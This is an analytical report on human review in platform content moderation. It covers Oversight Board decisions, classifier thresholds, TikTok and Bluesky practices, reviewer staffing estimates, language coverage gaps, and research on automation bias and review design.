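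| Comparison | Difference in score | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor over algorithm | 0.78 | 0.60 | No |
| Expert panel over contractor | 1.02 | 0.60 | No |
| Expert panel over algorithm | 1.81 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Expert panel over jury of users | 1.68 | 0.61 | Yes |

The study was small, so it can't rule out that people prefer contractors to algorithms by nearly two points. But when Pan and colleagues asked participants to compare the four directly, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial and 46% called the contractor the least impartial. Many suspected that a single person would apply personal opinions or follow the platform's agenda. Some of those who trusted the algorithm most did so only if someone checked its decisions or users could appeal to a human.

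Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points compared with complete disagreement, four times the gap between the scores for experts and algorithms. Agreement raised scores by about the same amount for every kind of moderator, so there was no sign that people prefer a human only when they dislike the result.

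Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, also found that people trusted AI as much as humans. They randomly assigned 676 participants to 18 versions of a system that classified posts that were about suicide or contained hate speech. The moderator was AI, a human or both. Participants trusted the AI more when they thought of machines as accurate and objective, and less when they thought of them as unable to make subjective judgements. Letting participants suggest words for the AI to look for also increased trust, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*. In a second study, Molina and Sundar found that conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation (Penn State).

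These experiments predate the use of large language models for much of moderation, and the participants were judging decisions about other people's posts, which is different from losing your own account. *Who, Why, and How* gets closer to the people affected by examining how 9.3 million Reddit users behaved after 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. But the study is observational, and if bots mostly remove spam while people mostly deal with arguments, the two groups of users would probably behave differently afterwards whoever had moderated them.

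The evidence suggests that a platform will do little to reassure onlookers by stating that "a person reviewed this post." Accurate decisions should help more, and there is some evidence that a visible expert panel for disputed cases helps too. The case for reviewers who correct errors still stands, since a person can improve a decision without making it more popular.

### Extra review for prominent accounts

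Platforms concerned about their reputation tend to assign reviewers where a mistake would attract attention. Meta's cross-check programme, which kept the Pakistani parliament video online while experts examined it, is meant for high-profile users and pages with large audiences. The public learned the extent of the programme in 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents about it.

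In a December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board found that Meta's cross-check programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, the purpose Meta had claimed for it. Decisions took more than five days on average, and the posts usually stayed up in the meantime. The Board later wrote in its five-year report that Meta had implemented the programme "unfairly, disadvantaging regular users", and that the company had since addressed the bias.

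A reasonable argument for treating large accounts differently is that if Meta wrongly deletes a news outlet's video before an election, thousands of people lose access to it. But a large audience also makes a missed violation worse. If 200,000 people a day see a threatening post, a million will have seen it by the end of a five-day review. Large accounts therefore need review that is both faster and more careful, and cross-check only made it more careful.

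In October 2026 CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Board that enforcement was still inconsistent for accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. CyberWell has an interest in the matter because it wants more of these posts removed, but its concern is a natural response to a system that is slow to act against popular accounts.

### The Oversight Board's decision on account bans

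On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent account ban. The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers, whom Meta had banned in 2025. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third called her a "whore". Meta had not promptly reviewed either threat. The journalist complained to people she knew at the company, who twice passed her complaint to internal teams. After the first review Meta removed only the insult. Meta found the threats in the second review, which led to the ban.

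In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board upheld the ban but was seriously concerned that a journalist had needed personal contacts to get Meta to act. Most campaigns for human review are about wrongful removals, but here a person in danger needed a reviewer to notice missed violations. Someone without contacts at Meta might never have got one.

The Board also criticised how Meta had treated the man before the ban. Meta had restricted his account ten times, but each time it only stopped him from broadcasting live. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts, so there was no penalty between losing live video and losing the account.

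More than 750 public comments met the Board's conditions for submission, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many wrote that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others believed that no person had been involved even in their appeals, some of which Meta had rejected within moments. These commenters chose to write in, so their stories can't show how often Meta gets bans wrong. But an almost instant rejection is fairly good evidence that nobody read the appeal.

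The Board responded with principles for the whole industry. It considers an appeal ineffective if the platform reruns the same automated process on the same information. It also says users should be able to explain themselves in writing, and platforms should prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation can end an account.

This is a weaker demand than EFF's, which is for people to decide every appeal. If software decides which cases are borderline, it will miss the ones where it is confidently wrong. For example, if a classifier rates a father's holiday photograph as 99% likely to be child abuse material, it will not flag his case as borderline. A safer rule would send every appeal against a permanent ban to a person, whatever the software's score.

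The decision also binds Meta very little. It was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations. Meta chose the case, and users still cannot appeal account bans to the Board.

### The inquiry into language models

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models in moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They also warned that models still struggle with sarcasm and coded language. They called for independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating, but did not ask Meta to keep a person involved in each decision.

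On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a public inquiry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the models. The Board plans to publish guidance for all companies.

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may learn things that outside researchers cannot. But unless Meta publishes the underlying data, readers will have to rely on the Board's account of how well the system works. The guidance may also come late for Meta. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that in June the company was already planning to send more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year.

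### When a promise becomes a legal claim

A platform that promises human review to protect its reputation may create a legal duty it did not otherwise have. US law, which the FTC enforces, forbids companies from misleading consumers about things that matter to their choices, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar rule. If a platform advertises that a person reads every appeal while software rejects most of them, it could break both laws, even if no moderation law requires human review.

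The closest American cases concern other promises about moderation. In July 2024 NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations by the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney, including one that it had falsely claimed its AI filtered out bullying. A false claim about human moderators would probably carry at least as much legal risk.

Section 230 may not protect a company that breaks its own moderation promises either. Yolo, another anonymous messaging app, told users that it would unmask and ban anyone who harassed others. Harassed users and the family of a boy who had killed himself sued because Yolo had not done so. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let their misrepresentation claims go ahead because they rested on Yolo's own promise, but it dismissed their claims that the app's design was unsafe.

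The wording of a promise therefore matters. YouTube's pledge of 10,000 people "working to address" bad content would be hard to prove false. A promise that "a trained person will review your appeal within 48 hours" is much more useful to the user and much riskier for the company. The risk is greater still when customers pay. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board had opened new accounts to buy Meta Verified, a subscription with round-the-clock email or chat support, and still got no meaningful help with their bans. Meta had promised them support, not a new decision, so they might well lose in court, but a company selling such a service should expect customers to argue that it broke its promise.

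It is better for a platform to promise only what it records and can prove, such as the share of appeals that a person decided, than to promise nothing, which lawyers may see as the safest course.

### Whether reputation adds to legal duties

Reputation clearly called for more than the law did in 2017, when no law obliged YouTube to hire reviewers, but it does not always do so. The Board's principle would let software reject appeals that look straightforward, while the more natural reading of Article 20(6) of the DSA requires a person to take part in each complaint, so a platform could follow the Board's advice and still break EU law.

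Concern for reputation can also lead a platform to choose visible review over more effective review. Suppose a platform can afford 100 more reviewers. It could have them watch its most popular channels, as YouTube did, and tell advertisers about it. Or it could assign them to appeals in Amharic, where its software may make many more mistakes. The second choice would probably correct more errors per reviewer, but few advertisers or American journalists would notice. Public pressure is a good reason to look for a problem, but the platform's own error rates are a better guide to where to assign reviewers.

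The reputational case for human review is strongest when a mistake would seriously harm someone who has no other way to be heard. Permanent bans and reports of credible threats qualify, but hiding a spam comment doesn't. A platform that sends spam to reviewers for the sake of appearances will have fewer reviewers available for serious threats, such as a photo of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

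Human review can itself cause a scandal, because moderators can suffer psychological harm from hours of violent and hateful material. Sundar argues that there is "an ethical need for automated content moderation" for this reason (Penn State), and the Board's co-chairs list sparing reviewers the worst content as a benefit of Meta's new models. This argument for automation is strong for another copy of a known abuse video, because a second look rarely changes the decision, although American police may still need someone to have opened the file. It is much weaker for a speech about hanging politicians, which is unlikely to traumatise reviewers and which software may misread.

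## Choosing which cases people see and how many reviewers that takes

A large platform can have people review only a tiny share of its posts, so it needs rules for choosing which ones. Those rules matter about as much as the number of reviewers, because even a thousand careful reviewers will correct few mistakes if the software mostly sends them cases it already gets right.

### Sending middling scores to people

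Many platforms send reviewers only the content that a classifier scores between two thresholds. The platform removes content that scores above the upper threshold and takes no action on content below the lower one. Reviewers then spend their time on cases where their judgement is most likely to change the result. The platform can also widen or narrow the range to match the workload to its staff, although a company that is cutting jobs can narrow it without telling anyone.

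Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels, shows what a platform can miss without such a band. In the code it released in 2024, an image gets a self-harm label only if it scores at least 0.96. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 harmful posts that the automated rules had missed. Of these, 22 had scored at least 0.55 but below the cut-off. A lower threshold for human review could have sent them to a reviewer, along with an unknown number of harmless posts. It would not have helped with the other 14, which scored highly only in categories that Bluesky's rules did not use.

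A band also fails when a classifier is confidently wrong. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services missed veiled hate speech and wrongly flagged both replies that argued against hate and slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. Such mistakes fall outside the band when their scores are extreme, so a platform needs another way to find them.

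### How TikTok divides the work

TikTok uses two thresholds to label videos, a system its engineers describe in unusual detail in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). TikTok uses the labels to train its moderation models and to measure how common each problem is, and they do not trigger removals by themselves. But choosing which videos people review is much the same problem as it is for removals, and mistakes in the labels can carry over into the models that do restrict videos.

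Before automation, TikTok had one person label each video for simple problems such as clickbait (single review). For more subjective problems, such as sexually suggestive content, two people labelled it independently and a third settled any disagreement (double review). In single review, TikTok now accepts an AI model's label if the model's score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. Otherwise a person labels the video too, and if that person disagrees with the model, a second person decides. In double review, the model replaces one of the two original reviewers.

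TikTok could save more by using a second model instead of a person, but Chen and colleagues found that additional models usually gave the same label as the first, so agreement between models is weak evidence that the label is right. A person who is no more accurate than the model can still be useful as a second reviewer if they make different mistakes.

The engineers tried many pairs of thresholds for sexually suggestive videos and kept those that at least matched the quality of human labelling. The best of these pairs let the model label 38.2% of videos alone. In actual use, the system reduced human labour by 27% for suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions. A platform that used the same thresholds for every rule would either have people review promotions unnecessarily or leave too many suggestive videos to the model.

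The human standard was not very high. Human labelling scored 0.73 on F1, the engineers' measure of quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system flags harmless videos or misses violations. Matching that score is a good reason to use the system to save money, but it gives little assurance to someone whose video is mislabelled.

Errors also differed between languages. For suggestive videos, the model's F1 ranged from 0.724 to 0.791 across the five largest language groups. In the weakest group, it wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos, compared with 8.6% overall. Chen and colleagues want a broader check for bias before the model labels more videos alone. Until then, TikTok could widen the band so that people review more videos from the weakest group, but only if it has enough reviewers who speak the language.

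### Putting the worst cases first

Reviewers may not reach the end of a queue, so its order matters. A platform can rank cases by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading and how much harm they could do. A post with a 30% chance of being a real death threat should come before one that is almost certainly a mild insult.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) tested how well publicly available classifiers rank tweets for review, using tweets from a single day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of them. The classifiers were poor at separating hate speech from merely offensive language, but they ranked hateful tweets high enough that about half were in the top 3.2% of scores. Newer models may do better, which would reduce the number of reviewers needed.

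The researchers then simulated a queue in which a tweet's priority was its hate score multiplied by log(1 + engagement). Engagement was the number of likes, replies and shares the tweet received in its first ten minutes, and the logarithm kept a few viral tweets from dominating the ranking. Reviewers handled 100 tweets an hour, and three people judged each tweet. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets, whether or not anyone engaged with them, would have cost 16.6%. Ranking by engagement saves so much because 11% of the hateful tweets attracted 80% of the engagement.

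The formula has a serious drawback for threats. It gives a tweet with no engagement a priority of zero, because log(1) is zero, and two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement. A death threat with no engagement therefore goes to the bottom of the queue, even though the person it was meant for may have read it. Ranking by spread is reasonable for propaganda, but threats and suicide risks need a separate queue.

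Staffing also depends heavily on how many people judge each case. The engagement target required 21,665 reviewer positions with three people per tweet, but 7,222 with one. A platform could need far fewer reviewers if it used one for clear cases and added others only for disputed ones, much as TikTok does.

### Leaving some kinds of case to software

Another approach is to let software decide only the kinds of case in which it has proved reliable. In an early demonstration, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to choose keywords that identified comments a model classified well. The model could then act only on comments containing those words.

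When the model was trained on similar comments, this worked better than either the model or keyword rules alone. When it was trained on different data, the workers' choices improved its results, but keyword rules alone still did better. The researchers had already seen this problem on Reddit, where a community's moderators asked them to switch off a version of their model because it flagged too many harmless comments. A platform should therefore test a model on its own posts before delegating anything to it, and test it again when the posts change.

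Bluesky divides moderation work between software and people by type of violation. Singh and colleagues measured a median delay of 5.5 seconds before a post received the label for pornography, but 8.4 days for rudeness and 10.8 days for threats. They inferred that software applies the pornography label and people apply the other two, and Bluesky's transparency report supports this. It makes sense for people to judge threats, which depend on context, but threat labels took the longest of the three even though speed could matter most for them.

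In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, researchers found 17 that deserved one of the labels people usually apply. Bluesky had labelled none of them. Its moderators mostly see what users report, so most of these posts probably never reached a person. A platform that reserves a category for human judgement still needs software to look for possible cases.

Some companies decide which cases get human review by who raised them. Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, promises that a person will review every user report and every appeal. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that Snapchat uses no automation to review notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national authorities recognise for their expertise in illegal content. Users can easily understand such a rule. It takes little work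 for Snapchat, which reported about 400 actions on trusted flaggers' notices in the second half of 2025, but a platform that promises to read every report also has to read the false ones that organised groups send in.

### What the queue costs in staff

A hypothetical platform receives 100 million posts a day, of which 500,000 break a rule. Its software removes 420,000 posts, 20,000 of them wrongly, and sends another 300,000 to reviewers. The reviewers find 60,000 more violations, and the remaining 40,000 violating posts stay up.

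At one minute a case, reviewing the queue takes 5,000 hours a day. A reviewer who works six productive hours a shift can handle 360 cases, so the platform needs 833 reviewers at work every day. Because each works five days out of seven, it must employ about 1,167. Holidays, illness and sudden peaks would raise that number, which also excludes staff who handle complaints.

A law might also require a person to check every automatic removal. That would add 420,000 cases a day and about 1,633 staff.

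| Work | Cases a day | Staff at one minute a case | Staff at two minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the queue | 300,000 | 1,167 | 2,333 |
| Check every automatic removal | 420,000 | 1,633 | 3,267 |
| Both | 720,000 | 2,800 | 5,600 |

One minute is realistic for reviewing a short video, since Chen and colleagues report that people take 35 to 80 seconds to label each one, but it is far too short for a ten-minute speech in parliament. Anyone who proposes a review requirement should state how long each review should take, because that affects the cost as much as the number of cases does.

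Reviewing the queue also finds more per hour, with one violation for every five minutes of work. Checking all the removals would uncover one mistake every 21 minutes, even if the reviewers caught every one. That may still be worthwhile, since a wrongful removal can silence someone, but there are ways to find many of the mistakes with less reviewer time.

Reviewing a random sample takes the fewest extra employees. Four could check 1,000 automatic removals a day. They would find about 48 mistakes, which would put the share of wrong removals at roughly 5%, give or take a little over one percentage point. A random sample can catch the high-confidence errors that a middle band misses, and it shows whether a threshold needs to move. But as with sampled complaints, most users affected by mistakes get no correction.

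Sampling is much less efficient for finding missed violations. If reviewers make no mistakes, the 40,000 missed violations are spread among more than 99 million posts that nobody reviewed, or about one in 2,500. A random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. The platform would do better to sample heavily just below the lower threshold and lightly elsewhere, then correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total. It also needs separate samples for languages with few posts, which would barely appear in a general sample.

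Requiring human review regardless of the classifier's score makes sense when a single mistake does great harm, as with permanent account bans. But platforms also close huge numbers of fake accounts, and reviewing each one would waste reviewers' time. A workable rule could require review for established accounts and leave newly created spam accounts to software.

If the invented platform bans 2,000 established accounts a day and reviewers spend ten minutes on each, it needs about 78 more employees. That is less than a twentieth of the staff required to check every removal, and each affected user's case gets ten times as much review time. For a legislator who can win only one review requirement, this one probably offers the most benefit for the staff it requires.

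### What platforms report about their reviewers

Very large platforms published their first moderator counts by language on the European Commission's standard template in February 2026. The numbers are still hard to compare. Trujillo and colleagues point out that a moderator who speaks several languages may be counted several times, so adding up the counts can greatly overstate the workforce.

Their comparison of eight social media platforms found other oddities in the moderator counts. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in it. Meta's counts for languages such as Spanish and Portuguese include people who also moderate content from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators as "language-agnostic" without explaining what they do. X's count of moderators proficient in English was higher than its total number of moderators.

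Total moderator counts are a little more useful. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The 2026 total is more than the invented platform needs for both its tasks at one minute a case, but TikTok's moderators may also handle complaints, long videos and cases that need two reviewers.

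TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, Social Media Today reports. A stricter rule that required people to check every automatic removal would add about 540,000 reviews a day. Under the assumptions of the worked example, that would take roughly 2,100 extra staff, fewer than the roughly 2,600 TikTok has cut since its 2024 report. Those cuts suggest that TikTok could meet the requirement, though it would be expensive and probably a poor use of so many people.

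#### Languages with few reviewers or none

A platform can have many moderators and still have none for some languages. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish. It had six for Estonian and eight for Croatian, and the Croatian moderators also handled Serbian posts (Euronews (2024)). TikTok still stated that it covered at least one official language of every EU member state. It could do so because English is an official language in Malta and Ireland, but that does not help someone whose post is in Maltese. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, gives higher figures from TikTok's 2024 and 2025 reports, with 29 moderators for Croatian and 38 for Bulgarian.

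*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six companies and finds that smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. It also finds that speakers of the world's biggest languages can be short of reviewers, since Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have far fewer moderators than English relative to the amount of content.

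Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderation on X using the staff numbers it reported in 2023 and assuming that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. In the simulation, those moderators could prevent a meaningful share of engagement with hate in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Arabic needed at least ten times as many reviewers as German for a similar result, partly because the classifier ranked Arabic tweets less well. Platforms need more reviewers per post in the languages where their software performs worst, but they often have fewer.

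Small languages are also expensive because of scheduling. If one in 2,000 cases in the invented platform's queue is in Maltese, that is 150 cases a day, or two and a half hours of work, which one part-time employee could handle. But a platform that must obey a removal order within an hour can't always wait until morning, so it may need a Maltese speaker on duty around the clock. That takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. TikTok's six Estonian moderators would have been just enough to cover their language this way.

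Without a Maltese reviewer, the platform can let software decide the doubtful cases or give a machine translation to someone who reads English. Machine translation is now good enough for many posts, but it can lose the slang or irony that would decide a case, and the reviewer may not notice. A rule that sets only a total number of reviewers allows both practices. A better rule would require a qualified speaker to be available within a fixed time for each language the platform offers. Platforms with too little Maltese work to justify their own team could share one.

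## Making the review more than a signature

Human review adds only delay and cost if reviewers confirm whatever the software suggests, even when a platform sends the right cases to enough people. Some of the causes are practical, such as a quota or a missing translation. Another is psychological and persists even when reviewers mean to do the job well.

### What a reviewer needs to change an outcome

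Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software. They may lack it because the review tool offers only a "confirm" button, or because they need a supervisor's approval for every reversal but not for agreement. The reversal rate then stays close to zero. A low rate can also mean that the software is accurate, so the platform has to compare it with an independent estimate of the error rate. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, about 5% of automatic removals were wrong. If reviewers checked all of those removals and reversed only 0.2%, they either missed nearly all the mistakes or could not act on them.

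Reviewers also need to see the whole post and its context, such as the thread it replies to or the rest of the video. When a platform withholds this context, its front-line decisions often change when someone who can see more of it reviews the case. The experts who cleared the Pakistani speech relied heavily on who had posted it and why.

Knowing the language matters most where software misclassifies crude speech as hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were offensive but attacked no protected group. Legal knowledge matters when national law decides the case. German law, for instance, treats public incitement to crime and incitement to hatred as separate offences. A reviewer who lacks this knowledge is likely to give reasons that would fit any post, such as "this breaks our rules".

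Some cases take longer to review than others, and a flat quota does not account for this. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) timed 1,854 Americans as they compared pairs of posts against a policy like X's, and found that difficulty affected people and AI models in similar ways. Time stamps can reveal the most rushed reviews, since a reviewer who closes a ten-minute speech after 40 seconds has not watched it.

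Reviewers must be able to overrule the software without being penalized. If an employer scores them on how often they match the software's label, every justified correction lowers their score. A platform can test for this by giving reviewers some unscored cases with the label hidden. If they catch many more mistakes in those cases than in their daily work, either the scoring or seeing the label is keeping them from correcting the software.

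### How a machine's answer changes a person's

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. A moderator might remove a joke because a classifier scored it as a threat, or approve a video with a threat in its soundtrack because the software highlighted only the caption.

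Relying on software that is usually right can be sensible, as long as people keep looking for signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links the failure to look for these signs to mental shortcuts and to a belief that the system has better judgment than its user. This bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a platform can influence it.

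In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Each person saw twelve posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke and write down their reasons. A third worked without AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both groups with AI help, the researchers made the advice right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

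| Form of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a justification | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

A justification did not protect people from a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions misled people most when they named a closely related provision and least when they were irrelevant. This is a bad sign for moderation, because the mistakes that good software still makes will often be plausible.

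Showing people arguments on both sides made them slower. When the AI was right, their median decision time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 for people shown a single suggestion. The arguments also did not improve the reasons people wrote. When the AI proposed an overly broad offence, more than 80% of participants in both groups chose a severe penalty such as removal.

Whether the arguments are worth the extra time depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were right nine times out of ten, these figures imply that people would be about 83% accurate with a single suggestion and 81% with arguments, while the AI alone would be 90% accurate. Trained moderators might do better than the participants, who were ordinary users and received wrong advice half the time. Still, human review may reduce accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong, even if it helps when the AI is often wrong.

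People can also ignore good advice. In *ComplLLM* (2026), Guo, Hartline and colleagues had 232 people judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large pool of annotators, and every participant saw the opinion of one group from that pool. With only this opinion, participants were right 49.8% of the time. When they also saw a trained model's direct prediction, they were right 48.2% of the time, although no other form of help contained more useful information. When a model instead pointed out cues that the group had tended to miss, accuracy rose to 60.9%. Directing people's attention helped them more than giving them a prediction, though 60.9% is still a poor score on a yes-or-no question.

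Advice can reduce some biases and introduce others. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Half of them saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written it based on crowd moderators' verdicts. Without advice, participants leaned towards the merchant when a statement cited rules, threatened consequences, offered compensation, used technical terms or was longer.

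The advice weakened four of these five biases but strengthened the bias toward cited rules. It also created a new bias toward statements containing a link, even though the links led to nothing. One participant trusted them because the AI had supposedly verified them. A moderation team can easily make the same mistake if the reviewer assumes the software has checked the facts and the software's designers assume the reviewer will. The study was small and measured which way people leaned, not whether they were right.

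Working reviewers may also trust AI too much. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five of a company's own reviewers checked 120 AI-made advertisements with the help of an AI judge. They accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product shown, although only 46% of such findings had matched labels from people who hadn't seen the findings. The two figures come from different samples, so it is unclear how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

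The AI's findings also made the reviewers' marking more alike. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when working without the findings, but a similar number to the others when working with them. Reviewers who rely on the same AI can agree and all be wrong, so the consistency a manager might welcome does not necessarily mean the reviews are more accurate.

### When a person makes the result worse

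Two older results from other fields are now mostly of historical interest, since both AI and people's experience of it have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters given a better AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Similarly, when a platform improves its classifier, its reviewers may pay less attention to the remaining errors.

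The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

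They illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These experiments mostly predate current models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

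The pooled results are averages over whole tasks, so they do not show that moderators usually make things worse. A platform can reserve its reviewers for the cases where its software is weak. If people are better than the software at those cases, then those cases belong to the group in which combinations did best. But a low confidence score does not prove that a person would do better, because some posts are hard for everyone. A platform has to test its reviewers on low-confidence posts to find out.

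### The case against relying on oversight

Several scholars doubted human oversight before most of this evidence existed. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do the job the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the person in charge and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. He wants agencies to justify the algorithm first, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

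Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) makes a related criticism of Facebook, treating its moderators as an example of "quasi-automation", which is essentially nominal review. Madeleine Clare Elish focuses more on what happens after a failure. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A platform would be using its staff this way if it gave a reviewer 20 seconds and a high risk score to judge a war photograph, then blamed the deletion on "a reviewer's error".

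Green's point about legitimacy is most persuasive where an agency could manage without the algorithm. A large platform can't moderate without software, so ending human review would leave the flawed classifier in place with even less supervision. His argument still applies to optional uses of a classifier, such as enforcing a vague rule in a language it handles badly.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms now looks too general. Untrained participants in the German experiment who were given arguments on both sides were right 74% of the time when the AI was wrong. But Green is right about who should have to prove that oversight works, so a platform that relies on its reviewers as a safeguard should show that they catch the software's mistakes.

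A company can address much of Wagner's criticism by giving its moderators more time, information and authority. EU law partly addresses Elish's, because fines under the Digital Services Act fall on the platform, not the moderator. However, an employer can still discipline a moderator for a mistake that the system made likely.

### Redesigning the review

A platform can hide the machine's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The platform could then have a second person settle any disagreement between the reviewer and the software, much as TikTok does when it labels videos. Reviewers would lose some useful help if the software hid everything, since it can find the ten seconds that matter in an hour-long video. The *ComplLLM* result suggests a compromise in which the software shows reviewers where to look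 but withholds its verdict.

Another option is to show reviewers the case against the machine's answer. Besides the German experiment, *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) supports this. Its participants wrote notes in an exercise modelled on Community Notes, the X feature in which users write corrections to misleading posts. They could revise their notes after receiving supportive, neutral or opposing feedback, and engaging with counterarguments improved the results. Because reviewers need extra time to read the opposing case, this suits account bans better than spam.

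Splitting the decision into smaller questions may also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people working on low-confidence cases adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. People who answered separate parts of a task without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same over-reliance. A moderator could first decide whether a post names a target, then whether the author is quoting someone, and finally whether the post is a threat. In the AutoAnalysis results, human-AI combinations also did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, though this does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

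#### Second reviewers

A second reviewer helps only if their judgement is independent. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the machine's mistakes. If two people judge separately, make unrelated errors, and can each trigger a further look, only 9% of the mistakes will get past both. If the second person sees that a colleague agreed with the machine's label, the figure could stay close to 30%, and the platform would pay twice for nearly the same result. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict costs nothing, but it does not help with posts that mislead everyone in the same way.

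#### Planted test cases

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A platform could do something similar by mixing posts whose correct labels are known into the review queue and attaching a wrong machine label to some of them. The share of wrong labels that reviewers correct directly measures how well they resist automation bias.

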